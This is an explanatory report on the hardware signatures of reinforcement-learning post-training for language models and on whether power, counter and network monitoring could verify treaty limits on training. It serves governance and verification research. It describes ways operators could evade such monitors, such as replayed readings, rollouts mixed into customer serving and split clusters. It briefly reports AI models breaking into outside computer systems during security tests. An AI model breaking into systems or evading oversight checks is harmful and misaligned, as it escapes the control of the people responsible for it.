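# Hardware signatures of reinforcement-learning post-training for language models

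## Reinforcement-learning post-training and what a hardware monitor can observe

Reinforcement-learning post-training is a late stage in training a large language model. Developers start with a model that has already learned to predict text by training on a very large body of writing (pre-training). The model generates many responses to a set of tasks, and developers score the responses and adjust the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. The adjusted model then generates the next batch, and the cycle may repeat hundreds or thousands of times. Developers use this method mainly for tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems and code.

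The parts of this cycle use the processors differently. Generating responses is the same work as running a chatbot for customers, while adjusting the model is ordinary training. A hardware signature is a pattern in physical readings, such as power draw or network traffic, that is more likely under one kind of work than another. Signatures interest governments and researchers who want to check what large clusters of AI chips are doing without reading anyone's code, data or model.

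### How a language model generates text

A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It processes text as tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word. One pass through the network turns a sequence of tokens into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Inference means using a model in this way, without changing its weights.

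Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chip can process the whole prompt in parallel because every token is known in advance. In decode, the network produces the response one token at a time because each new token depends on the previous one, so a 2,000-token response takes one prefill pass and about 2,000 decode passes.

Each layer of the network computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and uses both when processing later tokens. Recomputing them for the whole text at every step would be wasteful, so the software stores them in the chip's memory, in the key-value cache. The cache grows by a fixed amount with each token, and the software can release the space once the response ends.

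### How training changes the weights

Training starts with a forward pass, which closely resembles prefill because the text already exists and the network computes the probability of each token in parallel. The software uses these probabilities to calculate a loss, a single number for how far the model is from the desired behavior. The backward pass then works back through the layers to compute the gradients, which show how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly.

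A backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so training on a token requires about three times as much arithmetic as reading it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, treat this extra work as a physical constraint on hiding training, because it uses energy however the operator arranges the software.

The optimizer step comes last and changes the weights. Software often runs several forward and backward passes on small batches and adds up the gradients before taking one optimizer step. The common Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for each weight, so the step moves a lot of data through memory but does little arithmetic. This makes it stand out in the chip's power draw. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current drawn by a single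 chip and found that the optimizer step leaves a brief, deep dip in power. They consider the step the most recognizable part of training.

Supervised fine-tuning needs only these operations because the model trains on a fixed set of example responses that the developer supplies. Reinforcement learning adds generating and scoring responses to the training loop.

### One update, worked through

The policy is the current version of the language model. A rollout is one response that the policy generates for training, or one whole episode if the task takes many steps. An update is one full turn of the training loop, from generating rollouts to passing the new weights back to the chips that generate rollouts. One update may contain several optimizer steps.

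Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a widely used method for such an update. Suppose the prompt asks for the sum of the first 40 odd numbers, which is 1,600. The policy generates eight responses, which differ because the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Two responses reach 1,600, so a checking program gives each of them a reward of 1 and each of the other six a reward of 0.

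GRPO then measures each response against its own group. The advantage of response *i* is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Here the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. The trainer (the chips that compute gradients) runs forward and backward passes over all eight responses and applies each response's advantage to every token in it. The optimizer step then makes the tokens of the two correct responses more likely and those of the six wrong ones less likely.

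A limit keeps this push from going too far. For each token the trainer computes a ratio ρ, the token's probability under the weights now in training divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The token contributes

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

to the quantity that training tries to raise, where "clip" holds ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, a token in a correct response stops pushing on the weights once its probability has risen by 20 percent. At the first optimizer step after generation, ρ is 1 for every token and the limit has no effect. It begins to matter when the trainer takes several steps on the same rollouts, or when the rollouts come from older weights. The original recipe also penalizes the policy for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model, at the price of one more forward pass per rollout. Some later variants drop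 the penalty.

If all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The chips still had to generate all eight responses, so an outside observer would record the same generation load as for a useful prompt. This is one reason the amount of generation is a poor measure of how much a model has changed.

A real update covers many prompts. When the trainer finishes, the software sends the new weights to the generator (the chips that produce rollouts), and the next update begins. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such weight transfer.

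GRPO takes its clipping rule from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict at each token how much reward the response will eventually earn, and the advantage reflects how much the result differed from that prediction. PPO can therefore work with a single response per prompt, whereas GRPO needs several to compare. The critic is often about as large as the policy and needs its own forward passes, backward passes, optimizer steps and memory, so PPO does more training work per rollout than GRPO.

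### What an observer can measure

The easiest readings to collect come from the chip itself. Rahman and Tajdari polled nine counters built into Nvidia's processors once a second: processor utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction over PCIe, the link between a chip and its host computer. Polling does not measurably slow the work, and the readings include none of the model or its data. The counters do not cover NVLink, the direct connection between neighboring Nvidia chips, so weights or gradients sent only over NVLink do not appear as traffic. More detailed profiling is possible, but one method that Rahman and Tajdari cite adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time.

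These counters are only as reliable as the software that reads them. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator who controls that software could invent the readings or replay ones recorded during permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume protected hardware when the operator is under suspicion. A cloud company monitoring its own customers can rely on the counters more, because customers control only their programs, not the underlying machine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores timing and memory measurements for cases where neither the chip nor its host can be trusted. These measurements reflect real activity on the chip without relying on the vendor's counters.

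A current probe does not rely on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second, in windows of five seconds. Their detector performed nearly as well when they kept only one reading in 256, about 39,000 a second. The auditor needs physical access to the machine, and probably a continuing presence on site. The probe also does not respond to changes slower than 34 cycles a second. A chip that generates text for two minutes and then trains for one may draw quite different average power in the two phases, but the probe would not register that difference directly. It might still detect the switch through a change in the faster fluctuations, if someone recorded for long enough. This is an inference from how the probe works, and Gargiulo and Kulp did not test it.

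The five-second recording window also makes reinforcement learning harder to detect. Gargiulo and Kulp set up their training runs so that every recording contained at least one complete optimizer step. A reinforcement-learning update can last minutes, most of it without any optimizer step, so a random five-second sample could easily look like pure inference. Both studies distinguish training from inference with 97 to 98 percent accuracy on their own ordinary workloads, but neither lists reinforcement learning among the kinds of training it recorded.

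An observer can also meter the electricity of a whole building. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates this as deployable today for coarse detection and gives the training of the BLOOM language model as an example of a sustained load, at about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day (an average of 150 kilowatts). But power alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling, and Ansari found no published study that measures the false-alarm rate of such detection. A building meter also records the combined load of unrelated jobs, which makes each one harder to identify, since one may start training just as another starts generating. A dedicated meter can take a few readings a second, whereas a billing meter may record only an average over many minutes.

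Network monitoring is the remaining channel. Ansari notes that cloud providers already log how chips are connected and how much bandwidth is in use, because they need both for billing and maintenance. These logs are promising for detecting reinforcement learning because weight transfers between separate machines have to cross the network. The logs record how much data moved and between which machines, but encryption hides the contents, and traffic inside a single server is not captured. Sampling rates are not standardized, and five-minute averages would obscure a transfer that lasts a few seconds.

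To recover a repeating rhythm, an observer needs more than two readings per cycle. That rule gives each channel a range of time scales:

| Channel | Readings per second | Rhythms it can register directly |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip counters | about 1 | one cycle every 2 seconds, or slower |
| Current probe on one board | 10 million | 34 cycles a second, or faster |
| Building power meter | a few (4 assumed here) | 2 cycles a second, or slower |
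| Network monitoring | varies with the equipment | depends on the logging interval |

The first two rows do not cover frequencies between one cycle every two seconds and 34 cycles a second. Large synchronous training runs often complete an iteration about once a second, which falls in this gap. The gap is due more to polling settings than to physical limits, because the counters refresh tens of times a second and an observer could poll them faster. Still, results from one reading a second do not show what faster polling would reveal about the training loop.

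### Why anyone needs the distinction

Several proposals for international control of AI would restrict training and leave inference largely free. The most detailed, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, or arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Existing models could stay in service. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

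The agreement that Scher and colleagues describe restricts reinforcement learning. They define a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, and they list fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as examples. Post-training has a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP, which also covers any further training of models that existed before the agreement. They set this limit because, by mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many were or would be public. Nobody can stop people from running those models, but it might be possible to prevent large modifications to them.

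The ceiling is low enough that detection speed matters. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP. At the same efficiency, 10,000 chips would reach 10^23 in under three hours. Reinforcement learning would take longer because decode leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, but an inspector might still have only a modest number of updates from which to recognize the loop. The draft's definitions also leave open whether the operations used to generate rollouts count toward the ceiling. If they do not, an inspector has to separate rollout generation from training within a single run.

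For verification, Scher and colleagues list measurements of power, heat and network traffic alongside inspectors, cameras, on-chip mechanisms and the rerunning of declared workloads. They also suggest slow network cables, because training with the algorithms of 2025 needs much more bandwidth between chips than inference does. Reinforcement learning at least partly weakens this measure, because a group of chips that only generates rollouts is doing inference and could presumably do so over slow cables while chips elsewhere compute the gradients. Another reason to identify the training method as well as the amount of compute is that the draft allows runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list.

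Little of this machinery exists. Ansari notes that the compute rules of the European Union, the United States (since revoked) and the United Kingdom all rely on figures that developers report themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that could one day produce trustworthy reports of the compute, data and training techniques behind a model, but it leaves many engineering questions open. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists classifying and verifying computing workloads among the field's unsolved problems.

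### The pauses of summer 2026

After AI models broke into outside computer systems during security tests, two leading developers announced in August 2026 that they had paused some of their reinforcement learning. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run remained on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported a pause of several weeks in "higher-risk" reinforcement-learning environments (the tasks, tools and scoring programs in which a model practices). Most of the company's reinforcement learning had resumed by then.

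An outsider with hardware readings probably could not have confirmed either statement. OpenAI's pause depended on what a model was for, and hardware readings cannot show whether a model is intended for deployment or research. Anthropic's depended on which tasks the models were being trained on, and the same chips could have kept generating and training at the same rate on other tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company shut down a service its training relied on after discovering the break-in on July 20, and that computing for reinforcement learning then fell sharply. An outsider might have noticed that drop if nothing else filled the idle chips. On August 7 OpenAI limited work on its Astra model to more secure environments, and over the following week the allocation of chips to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2 percent. Allocation to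 other models rose by 17.2 percent and made up about 85 percent of the loss, which implies that the total fell by only about 2 percent. A building meter would probably not have distinguished a change that small from ordinary variation, even though work on the restricted model had dropped by more than half.

In its statement, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry. Such a mechanism would need either much more access than hardware readings provide or a rule based on something those readings can show.

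### The question in exact form

Reinforcement learning includes both training and inference, so telling the two apart is only part of a monitor's task. It is harder to distinguish reinforcement learning from training and inference that an operator runs in a different order.

Two operators could start with the same model, chips and prompts but train differently. The first runs the loop for 200 updates, generating rollouts for each update with the newest weights. The second generates the same number of responses in one round with the original weights, scores them, keeps the good ones and does supervised fine-tuning on that fixed set. If the second also trains on as many tokens as the first, their total energy use could be nearly equal, because both do a great deal of decode, run forward and backward passes, and take optimizer steps.

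The definitions imply two signals that might still differ. The loop returns to generation after every update, whereas the second operator switches from generation to training once. The loop also sends new weights to the generator about 200 times, which the second operator never has to do. Whether any of the instruments above can detect these differences depends on whether generation and training take turns on the same chips or run side by side on separate ones. An operator might also disguise them. Some cases fall between the two procedures. For example, someone who repeats the second procedure ten times, each time starting from the newly tuned model, is already running a slow version of the loop.

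A signal counts as evidence to the extent that the ratio

P(signal | loop) / P(signal | one round of generation, then fine-tuning)

departs from 1. High energy use may strongly suggest that a building contains busy AI chips and still leave this ratio close to 1. Repeated bursts of weight-sized traffic toward chips that are otherwise generating text could push it far higher, if a monitor can record them and if ordinary inference services seldom produce the same pattern.

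## Generating responses: how it loads the processors

In most published measurements, generating rollouts takes longer than scoring and training combined, so a monitor would mostly record text generation during reinforcement learning. The load starts high, when every chip has many responses to work on, and falls as they finish. A few very long responses then delay the end of the batch, leaving much of the hardware idle.

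### From a full batch to a few long responses

In synchronous training, the simplest arrangement, the optimizer step waits until the policy has finished every response in the batch. All the prompts arrive at once, and the generation software divides them among the chips. The chips run a short burst of prefill before starting decode. Memory read speed limits decode more than calculation speed does.

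A rough calculation shows why, using a model with 14 billion two-byte weights split across two of Nvidia's H800 chips (a version of the H100 for the Chinese market). Each chip has to read its 14 gigabytes of weights on every decode pass. At about 3.35 terabytes a second this takes a little over 4 milliseconds, whether the chip is working on one response or a hundred. The arithmetic for one token takes only about 0.014 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate, so roughly 300 responses would have to decode side by side before the arithmetic took as long as reading the weights. Reading the responses' key-value caches adds more memory traffic. When one response remains, the arithmetic units have work for about a three-hundredth of the time.

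Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollPacker*, measured this effect in a real batch. They trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on 32 H800s, with a batch size of 128, eight responses per prompt and a limit of 16,000 tokens per response. Three-quarters of the responses ended within 755 to 1,100 tokens, depending on the task, while the longest ran to the limit. If all the responses start together, three-quarters of them therefore finish within about 7 percent of the decode passes. Utilization peaked near 80 percent at the start, then fell to zero on chips that had finished their share, and those chips stayed idle until the whole batch was done.

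The early passes take longer than the late ones because more responses are active, so 7 percent of the passes takes more than 7 percent of the time. *ROSE* (2026) reports that three-quarters of rollouts finished within the first 30 percent of generation time, for multi-step tasks with two Qwen3 models (8 and 32 billion weights) on 16 H800s. In *RL in the Wild*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) show a similar trace from a 32-billion-weight model on 32 chips, with one chip at zero utilization late in generation while another was still working. They also found short, frequent gaps during decode, when the chips waited for the host computer to schedule the next pass. Measuring utilization once a second would miss these gaps.

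Idle chips account for only part of the lost time, because a chip generating its last few responses also runs inefficiently. In *TIDE*, Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two losses. To find the best achievable decode speed, they ran all of an update's rollouts on a single chip, which kept its batch as large as possible for as long as possible. They compared the chip-hours with those of an ordinary run in which generation and training took turns on the same chips.

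Idle and inefficient time together made up 17 to 40 percent of all chip-hours. The share was smallest for an 8-billion-weight model solving mathematics problems on four H100s, where chips were idle for 12.7 percent of the time and another 3.9 percent was lost to slow decoding. It was largest for a 7-billion-weight model writing database queries on eight H200s, where 30.0 percent of the time was idle and 9.8 percent was inefficient. Jacob and colleagues assumed that training itself ran at full efficiency, so the true losses may be larger.

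The database task wasted more time even though its responses were much shorter. Only 1 percent of them exceeded 1,400 tokens, but the longest reached 15,000. In the mathematics task, 1 percent exceeded 20,000 tokens and the longest reached 28,000. The waste depends on how much longer the last response takes than the others, and average length is a poor guide to that. On the H200s, 99 percent of the database rollouts finished within 36 seconds and the last one took 157. On four cheaper L40S chips, the times were 99 and 432 seconds.

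### What the chip's own counters would register

Gao and colleagues plotted the utilization of the chip's internal processing units. Nvidia's standard utilization counter, which Rahman and Tajdari polled, is cruder. It measures the share of time in which any program was running on the chip, so it would probably still read close to 100 percent while the chip decoded its last response. An observer with only that counter would miss the gradual decline and see only the sudden drop when the chip ran out of work.

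Memory readings have a similar problem. The key-value caches' memory needs rise early in the batch and fall in the tail. But common generation software reserves a large block of memory when it starts and manages the caches inside it, so the chip's reported memory use stays nearly constant. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on software-engineering tasks, reports cache use averaging 50 percent and peaking at 72 percent. Those readings came from the generation software, which an outside monitor could not normally access.

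If the reserved block fills up, the software discards the cache of an unfinished response and recomputes it later. Zhou and colleagues found that this happened often on programming tasks with 16 chips. Each recomputation is a burst of parallel work resembling prefill, so a memory shortage may be easier to detect from power draw than from the memory counter.

The best available power figures come from Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) estimates that the H100s generating its rollouts drew about 600 watts each. The training chips in the same runs were idle about 75 percent of the time and averaged 130 to 220 watts, so an idle chip must draw far less than a generating one. A cluster's total power should therefore fall in steps as individual chips finish all their responses. While a chip's batch is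 still shrinking, its power should fall more gently, because it still reads the model's weights from memory on every pass. These predictions are inferred from the averages, since neither the Olmo figures nor the utilization traces above show power as the last responses in a batch finish.

Clock speed is a less useful signal. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, found that Nvidia's default power management keeps clocks near their peak during decode and even while chips wait. On 32 H100s, where the observed peak was 1,980 megahertz, they lowered the clock to 1,800 for generation and 1,500 for training. This reduced energy per training token by 8.3 percent and throughput by 1 percent. An operator might make the same change just to reduce its electricity bill, and its readings would then differ from the ones used to train a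 classifier on default power levels.

### How much of an update generation takes

An update usually lasts minutes and can exceed an hour, according to Zhou and colleagues, whereas a step of ordinary training takes seconds. The share of an update spent generating responses varies widely with the task. For their survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 16 Huawei Ascend 910B processors, using prompt and response lengths from a week of customer traffic on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Generation took 49 percent of the time over the first 60 updates. When they kept the prompts and lengthened the responses to imitate extended reasoning, the share rose to 58 percent.

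| Source | Model | Processors | Task | Generation's share of update time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 32 H800 | Mathematics | 72% |
| | | | Code | 66% |
| | | | Answers scored by another model | 71% |
| *ROSE* | Qwen3-8B and 32B | 16 H800 | Multi-step tasks | over 70% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 16 Ascend 910B | Customer request lengths | 49% |
| | | | Same prompts, longer responses | 58% |
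| Zhou and colleagues | Several smaller models | A800 and H800 clusters | Code | over 80% |
| | | | Some video tasks | 30–40% |

Response length explains much of the spread in decode's share of the time. In the programming task that Zhou and colleagues studied, responses averaged 9,329 tokens and decode took 85.4 percent of the time in their detailed profile. In the video task, prompts averaged 3,123 tokens and responses 166.5, and decode took 11.7 percent. A monitor designed on the assumption that every training loop spends 70 percent of its time generating would misjudge the video task.

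The share also changes within a run. Sharma and colleagues predict how long generation will take in each update with

log T = β₀ + β₁·z(G) + β₂·z(L),

where T is the generation time, G the total number of tokens generated and L the number in the longest response. The function z takes the logarithm of each count and puts it on a standard scale, and the software fits the β coefficients to earlier updates. L appears separately because generation cannot end before its longest response does. One unusually long response can therefore stretch an update even if the total amount of text barely changes.

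### Choices that change the shape of the load

When several responses share a prompt, as in GRPO, the software can compute the prompt's keys and values once for all of them. This removes some prefill, but not much on mathematics problems, because the prompts are short. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 90 percent of prompts were under 200 tokens, while the median response was 8,388. They also found that responses to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths. Jacob and colleagues' software sends all the responses to a prompt to the same chip or group of chips so that they can share the cached keys and values. Together these facts suggest that a hard prompt could leave one chip with many long responses while other chips are idle.

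Response lengths also change as the policy learns. In the smaller models Zhou and colleagues tracked, responses to mathematics and programming problems grew longer during training, while responses in a search task grew shorter. Lengths changed much less in two 235-billion-weight models. However, one of them, trained to use tools, began calling them less often around update 30, and its prompts suddenly became shorter. An observer looking for a regular cycle would have to allow for its period changing over the run.

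Speculative decoding reduces the number of passes needed to generate a response. A fast draft model or other fast method predicts several tokens ahead, and the policy checks them all in one pass. The check uses arithmetic capacity that decode would otherwise leave idle, so speculative decoding helps most when few responses are still being generated. In *FlashNext-RL*, each pass produced 2.55 tokens on average. Because the same prompts come back later in training, some methods reuse earlier responses as drafts, which is seldom possible with customer requests.

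The gain from speculative decoding is uncertain. Jacob and colleagues tested a system called TLT, which turns speculative decoding on only when the batch is small. In the database task, each pass yielded 4.86 tokens, well above the 2.48 needed to break even, and decoding in the tail became 64 percent faster. In the mathematics task, each pass yielded 2.25 tokens, exactly the break-even point for that task. Overall training became slower in both cases because switching modes took time and the draft model used memory. If speculative decoding works well, the tail should become shorter and the processors should draw more power during it, though these tests did not record power.

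Gao and colleagues reduce the tail by changing which responses run together. Their method, tail batching, starts 1.25 times as many prompts as it needs and 1.25 times as many responses to each, then keeps the first to finish, so it starts about 56 percent more responses than it uses. Prompts that take too long go into a queue, and when the queue is full, the software runs them together in a separate long round. In a test on programming problems, four short rounds preceded each long one. The longest response in the short rounds was up to 8.9 times shorter than without the method, and the five updates together ran 1.48 times as fast.

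An observer would then see a cycle of five updates, with the long idle tail concentrated in the fifth. Gao and colleagues argue that the method only changes the order of the training examples, and they report nearly identical accuracy curves. Jacob and colleagues object that favoring fast responses skews the sample in each update. They prefer to gather the last responses onto fewer chips and start training on the freed chips, which fills the idle time with training rather than generation.

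### Pauses for tool calls

Some tasks require the policy to act as well as write. To fix a software bug, for example, it may write a command, wait for a separate computer to run it, read the result and continue. A chip running only one such rollout would sit idle during every command. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) notes that these stalls can last seconds. It describes a framework for training models to use tools, which keeps the chip busy by running many rollouts at once.

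In *FlashNext-RL*, each of the six generation engines (copies of the generation software with their own chips) had 112 rollouts open, of which about 77 were generating at any moment. The rest were between turns, mostly waiting for a command to finish. These pauses reduced the decode batch by about a third, but the chips still had rollouts to process.

*Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) points out that a rollout waiting for a command to finish still holds cache memory it isn't using. Each result then has to go through prefill before the policy can continue, which adds short bursts of heavy arithmetic throughout the batch. The bursts are heavier when the earlier text is no longer in the cache. *FlashNext-RL* found 85 percent of prompt tokens in the cache, whereas *VenusRL* (2026) describes caches that stay nearly full while the share of reusable text drops sharply, so the chips have to recompute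 much of the earlier text.

Averages over long periods can hide all of this. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) reports that veRL, a widely used training framework, averaged 45.2 percent processor utilization on tool-heavy tasks, compared with 93.2 percent for its own system, which overlaps generation and training. The published curves, averaged over every ten training steps, show which system wastes less time. But someone monitoring the chips with averages over the same interval could not tell whether they were waiting for tools, for long responses or for the next phase.

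### Compared with serving customers

Rollout generation runs the same prefill and decode operations on a chip as large-scale inference, usually with the same software. The two differ in when the work arrives and what the operator is trying to achieve. Morrison and colleagues call the rollout generator "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment," while Gholipour and colleagues insist that rollout is a distinct workload, but they disagree less than these descriptions suggest.

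Customer requests arrive irregularly, and traffic usually follows the working day. Because customers are waiting, a provider must keep some capacity free for sudden demand and cannot delay a request for long. In training, the whole batch is available at the start and no individual response is urgent, so the operator can fill every chip, delay some prompts and abandon others, as tail batching does. *RL in the Wild* publishes response lengths from seven training tasks without arrival times, because all the samples in an update can count as arriving together.

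The clearest sign of a synchronous rollout should be many chips starting work at the same moment, going idle one after another, and starting again together. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of power recordings from AI chips, describes steady customer serving as repeated swings between prefill and decode that never return to idle. A service with little traffic may go idle at night, but serving customers shouldn't make its chips stop and restart together every few minutes.

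Prompt and response lengths are a weaker clue. Zhou and colleagues note that customer requests tend to have long prompts and short responses, the reverse of their mathematics task. But their tool-use task looks more like customer traffic, with 90 percent of outputs under 513 tokens and inputs of up to 50,000. Gholipour and colleagues used the lengths of real customer requests for training, and no test based on length alone could separate the resulting rollouts from the original traffic.

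Tool pauses do not identify training either, because customers also use models that run commands. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) found median gaps of 6 to 10 seconds within customer sessions, in ordinary chat as well as tool-based work. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that sessions spent far more time idle than executing in a day of traffic from three deployed applications, including 35,037 coding-assistant sessions. Some of those pauses came from people thinking or approving an action, which an automated training run does not need. Very long gaps might therefore point to customers, but a monitor that measures a chip's total load cannot track individual sessions.

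An operator can also run rollouts and customer requests on the same chips. *ROSE* sends rollouts to chips that are serving customers whenever those chips have spare capacity. The rollouts fill the quiet periods in customer demand, which makes it harder to find the daily rhythm that might have shown that the chips were serving customers.

### Compared with offline batch jobs

Developers also generate text in bulk without training on it right away, such as when they test a new model on thousands of questions or produce synthetic data. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues report about 4.9 million processor-hours of data generation on the Frontier supercomputer. They estimate that an H100 doing equivalent work would draw about 600 watts, the same figure they give for rollouts.

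| | Synchronous rollout batch | Customer serving | Offline batch job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of work | All at once | Irregular, follows demand | All at once |
| Time limit for one response | None, unless it delays the batch | Short, because a customer is waiting | None, unless it delays the job |
| Typical load | Full, then a long tail | Varies with demand | Full, with a tail at the end |
| Responses per prompt | Usually several | Usually one | One or many |
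| Model weights | New after each update | Fixed for long periods | Fixed for the whole job |

The first four rows do little to distinguish a rollout batch from an offline job. Careful testing, like training, can involve generating several responses per prompt. Zhou and colleagues drew 32 responses to each question when they evaluated a trained model. Training software usually also records the probability of each generated token for the later weight update, but this adds little work, and an offline job may record the same numbers.

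Over a longer period, the tail may help distinguish synchronous training from offline generation. An offline job with a million prompts can start a new response whenever an old one finishes, so its chips stay full until the very end and the tail appears only once. A synchronous training run must wait for every response in a batch to finish before it updates the weights, so the tail recurs with each update. However, an offline job also produces repeated tails if it processes the prompts in separate chunks, perhaps to save results along the way. A training run can also avoid the repeated tails if it overlaps generation with training and keeps refilling the generation batch.

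None of the studies above tested whether an observer could tell a rollout batch from an offline one. If both use the same model, prompts, software and chips, there is little reason to expect a difference within a single batch, since the processors carry out nearly the same operations in the same order. Newly updated weights do not make a single rollout batch distinguishable either, because a decode pass moves the same number of bytes through memory whatever their values.

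## Scoring responses and updating the weights

Once the policy has finished its responses, the chips do most of the remaining work on whole responses in parallel, rather than one token at a time. Arithmetic speed therefore usually limits this work, and the chips should draw more power than during decode. Network speed matters most when chips exchange gradients, and memory speed matters most when the optimizer updates the weights.

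### Computing rewards

The load from scoring depends on where the reward comes from. For mathematics and code, the checking program runs on the host computer, so the AI chips sit idle unless the software schedules other work on them.

Zhou and colleagues describe two ways to score responses when no program can check the answer. A reward model, a language model trained to output a score, reads each response in one forward pass, which is a short burst of arithmetic. A judge model, usually a stronger general-purpose model, writes out its evaluation instead. *WeChat-YATT* (2025), which describes a training library, notes that letting the scoring model reason before it gives a score can improve the final policy. Scoring then includes decode, so memory speed limits it and an observer would record what looks like a second, smaller generation phase.

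Scoring produces little network traffic, since each response needs only one number. It also may not form a separate phase. *RPEG* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner for reinforcement-learning systems that can start scoring finished responses on some chips while other chips are still generating the rest.

### Recomputing token probabilities

The clipping rule needs each token's probability under the weights that generated it. Generation software can record this probability, but the value differs slightly from what training software would compute, because the two round and order their arithmetic differently. Many systems therefore recompute it by running the finished responses through the policy again in the training software. If the recipe includes the drift penalty, the responses also go once through the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, as *Reinforcement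 Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025) describes.

Arithmetic limits these passes. In the earlier decode example, the arithmetic took as long as reading the weights only once about 300 responses ran in parallel. A probability pass reaches that point with a single 300-token response because it processes all the tokens at once.

The output is one number per token. For 512 responses of 8,000 tokens each, that is about 16 megabytes at four bytes per number, far less than the weights. Zhou and colleagues found that veRL passed data between stages through one controlling computer, at about 0.015 gigabytes a second between servers, so 16 megabytes would take about a second. Video data takes much longer, and large batches sometimes exhausted the controller's memory and stopped the run.

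A probability pass can also produce heavy traffic between chips without changing any weights. Some training software splits the weights across many chips and gathers each layer just before using it. Every forward pass then moves roughly a full set of weights between chips, so a monitor could mistake this traffic for an update.

Sharma and colleagues found that lower clock speeds reduced power most during probability passes and training. That fits with heavy use of the arithmetic units, but it is weak evidence because they lowered the clock to 1,350 megahertz for these stages and only to 1,650 megahertz for generation.

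### The backward pass and the exchange of gradients

The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and long responses produce more of them than the chip can easily store. Software often discards some and recomputes them later, which can add almost a whole forward pass of arithmetic.

*LLM-PowerTrace* includes 1,788 fine-tuning runs with power readings every tenth of a second. The forward pass appears as a short interval of high power, while the backward pass lasts longer and its power varies more. These runs used sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. Rollouts for reasoning tasks are often several times longer, so each pass should last longer and be easier to detect with instruments that sample less often.

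In a large run, several chips or groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different responses. They have to combine their gradients before the optimizer step. Besta and colleagues estimate the time for a common method, in which the chips pass data around a ring, as

T = 2(p − 1)α + 2·((p − 1)/p)·M·β,

where p is the number of chips, M the size of the gradients in bytes, α the delay per message and β the time per byte. Take a model with 14 billion weights, two-byte gradients and 32 chips that each hold a copy. M is 28 gigabytes, and each chip sends about 54. At an assumed 50 gigabytes a second per chip, this takes 1.1 seconds. The amount depends on the size of the model, regardless of how many responses the chips processed or how long they were.

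Software can hide some of this time by sending the gradients of one layer while the chip still works on another. An observer would then see the traffic begin during the backward pass rather than after it. *Leto* (2026), a study of recovery from hardware failures during training, warns that the overlapping work can interfere, so timing each part separately does not give the true total.

Communication can still become the main limit. In the video task that Zhou and colleagues studied, it took 32.5 percent of training time, partly because chips with shorter videos had to wait for the others. Training on their mathematics task took 301 seconds on 32 chips and 449 seconds on 128. In a larger image-understanding run, training speed ranged from 341 tokens per chip per second on sequences of 31,280 tokens to 0.8 on sequences of 435. Short sequences give the chips too little arithmetic to do while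 data moves between them. A monitoring method based on high power throughout training would misclassify such a run.

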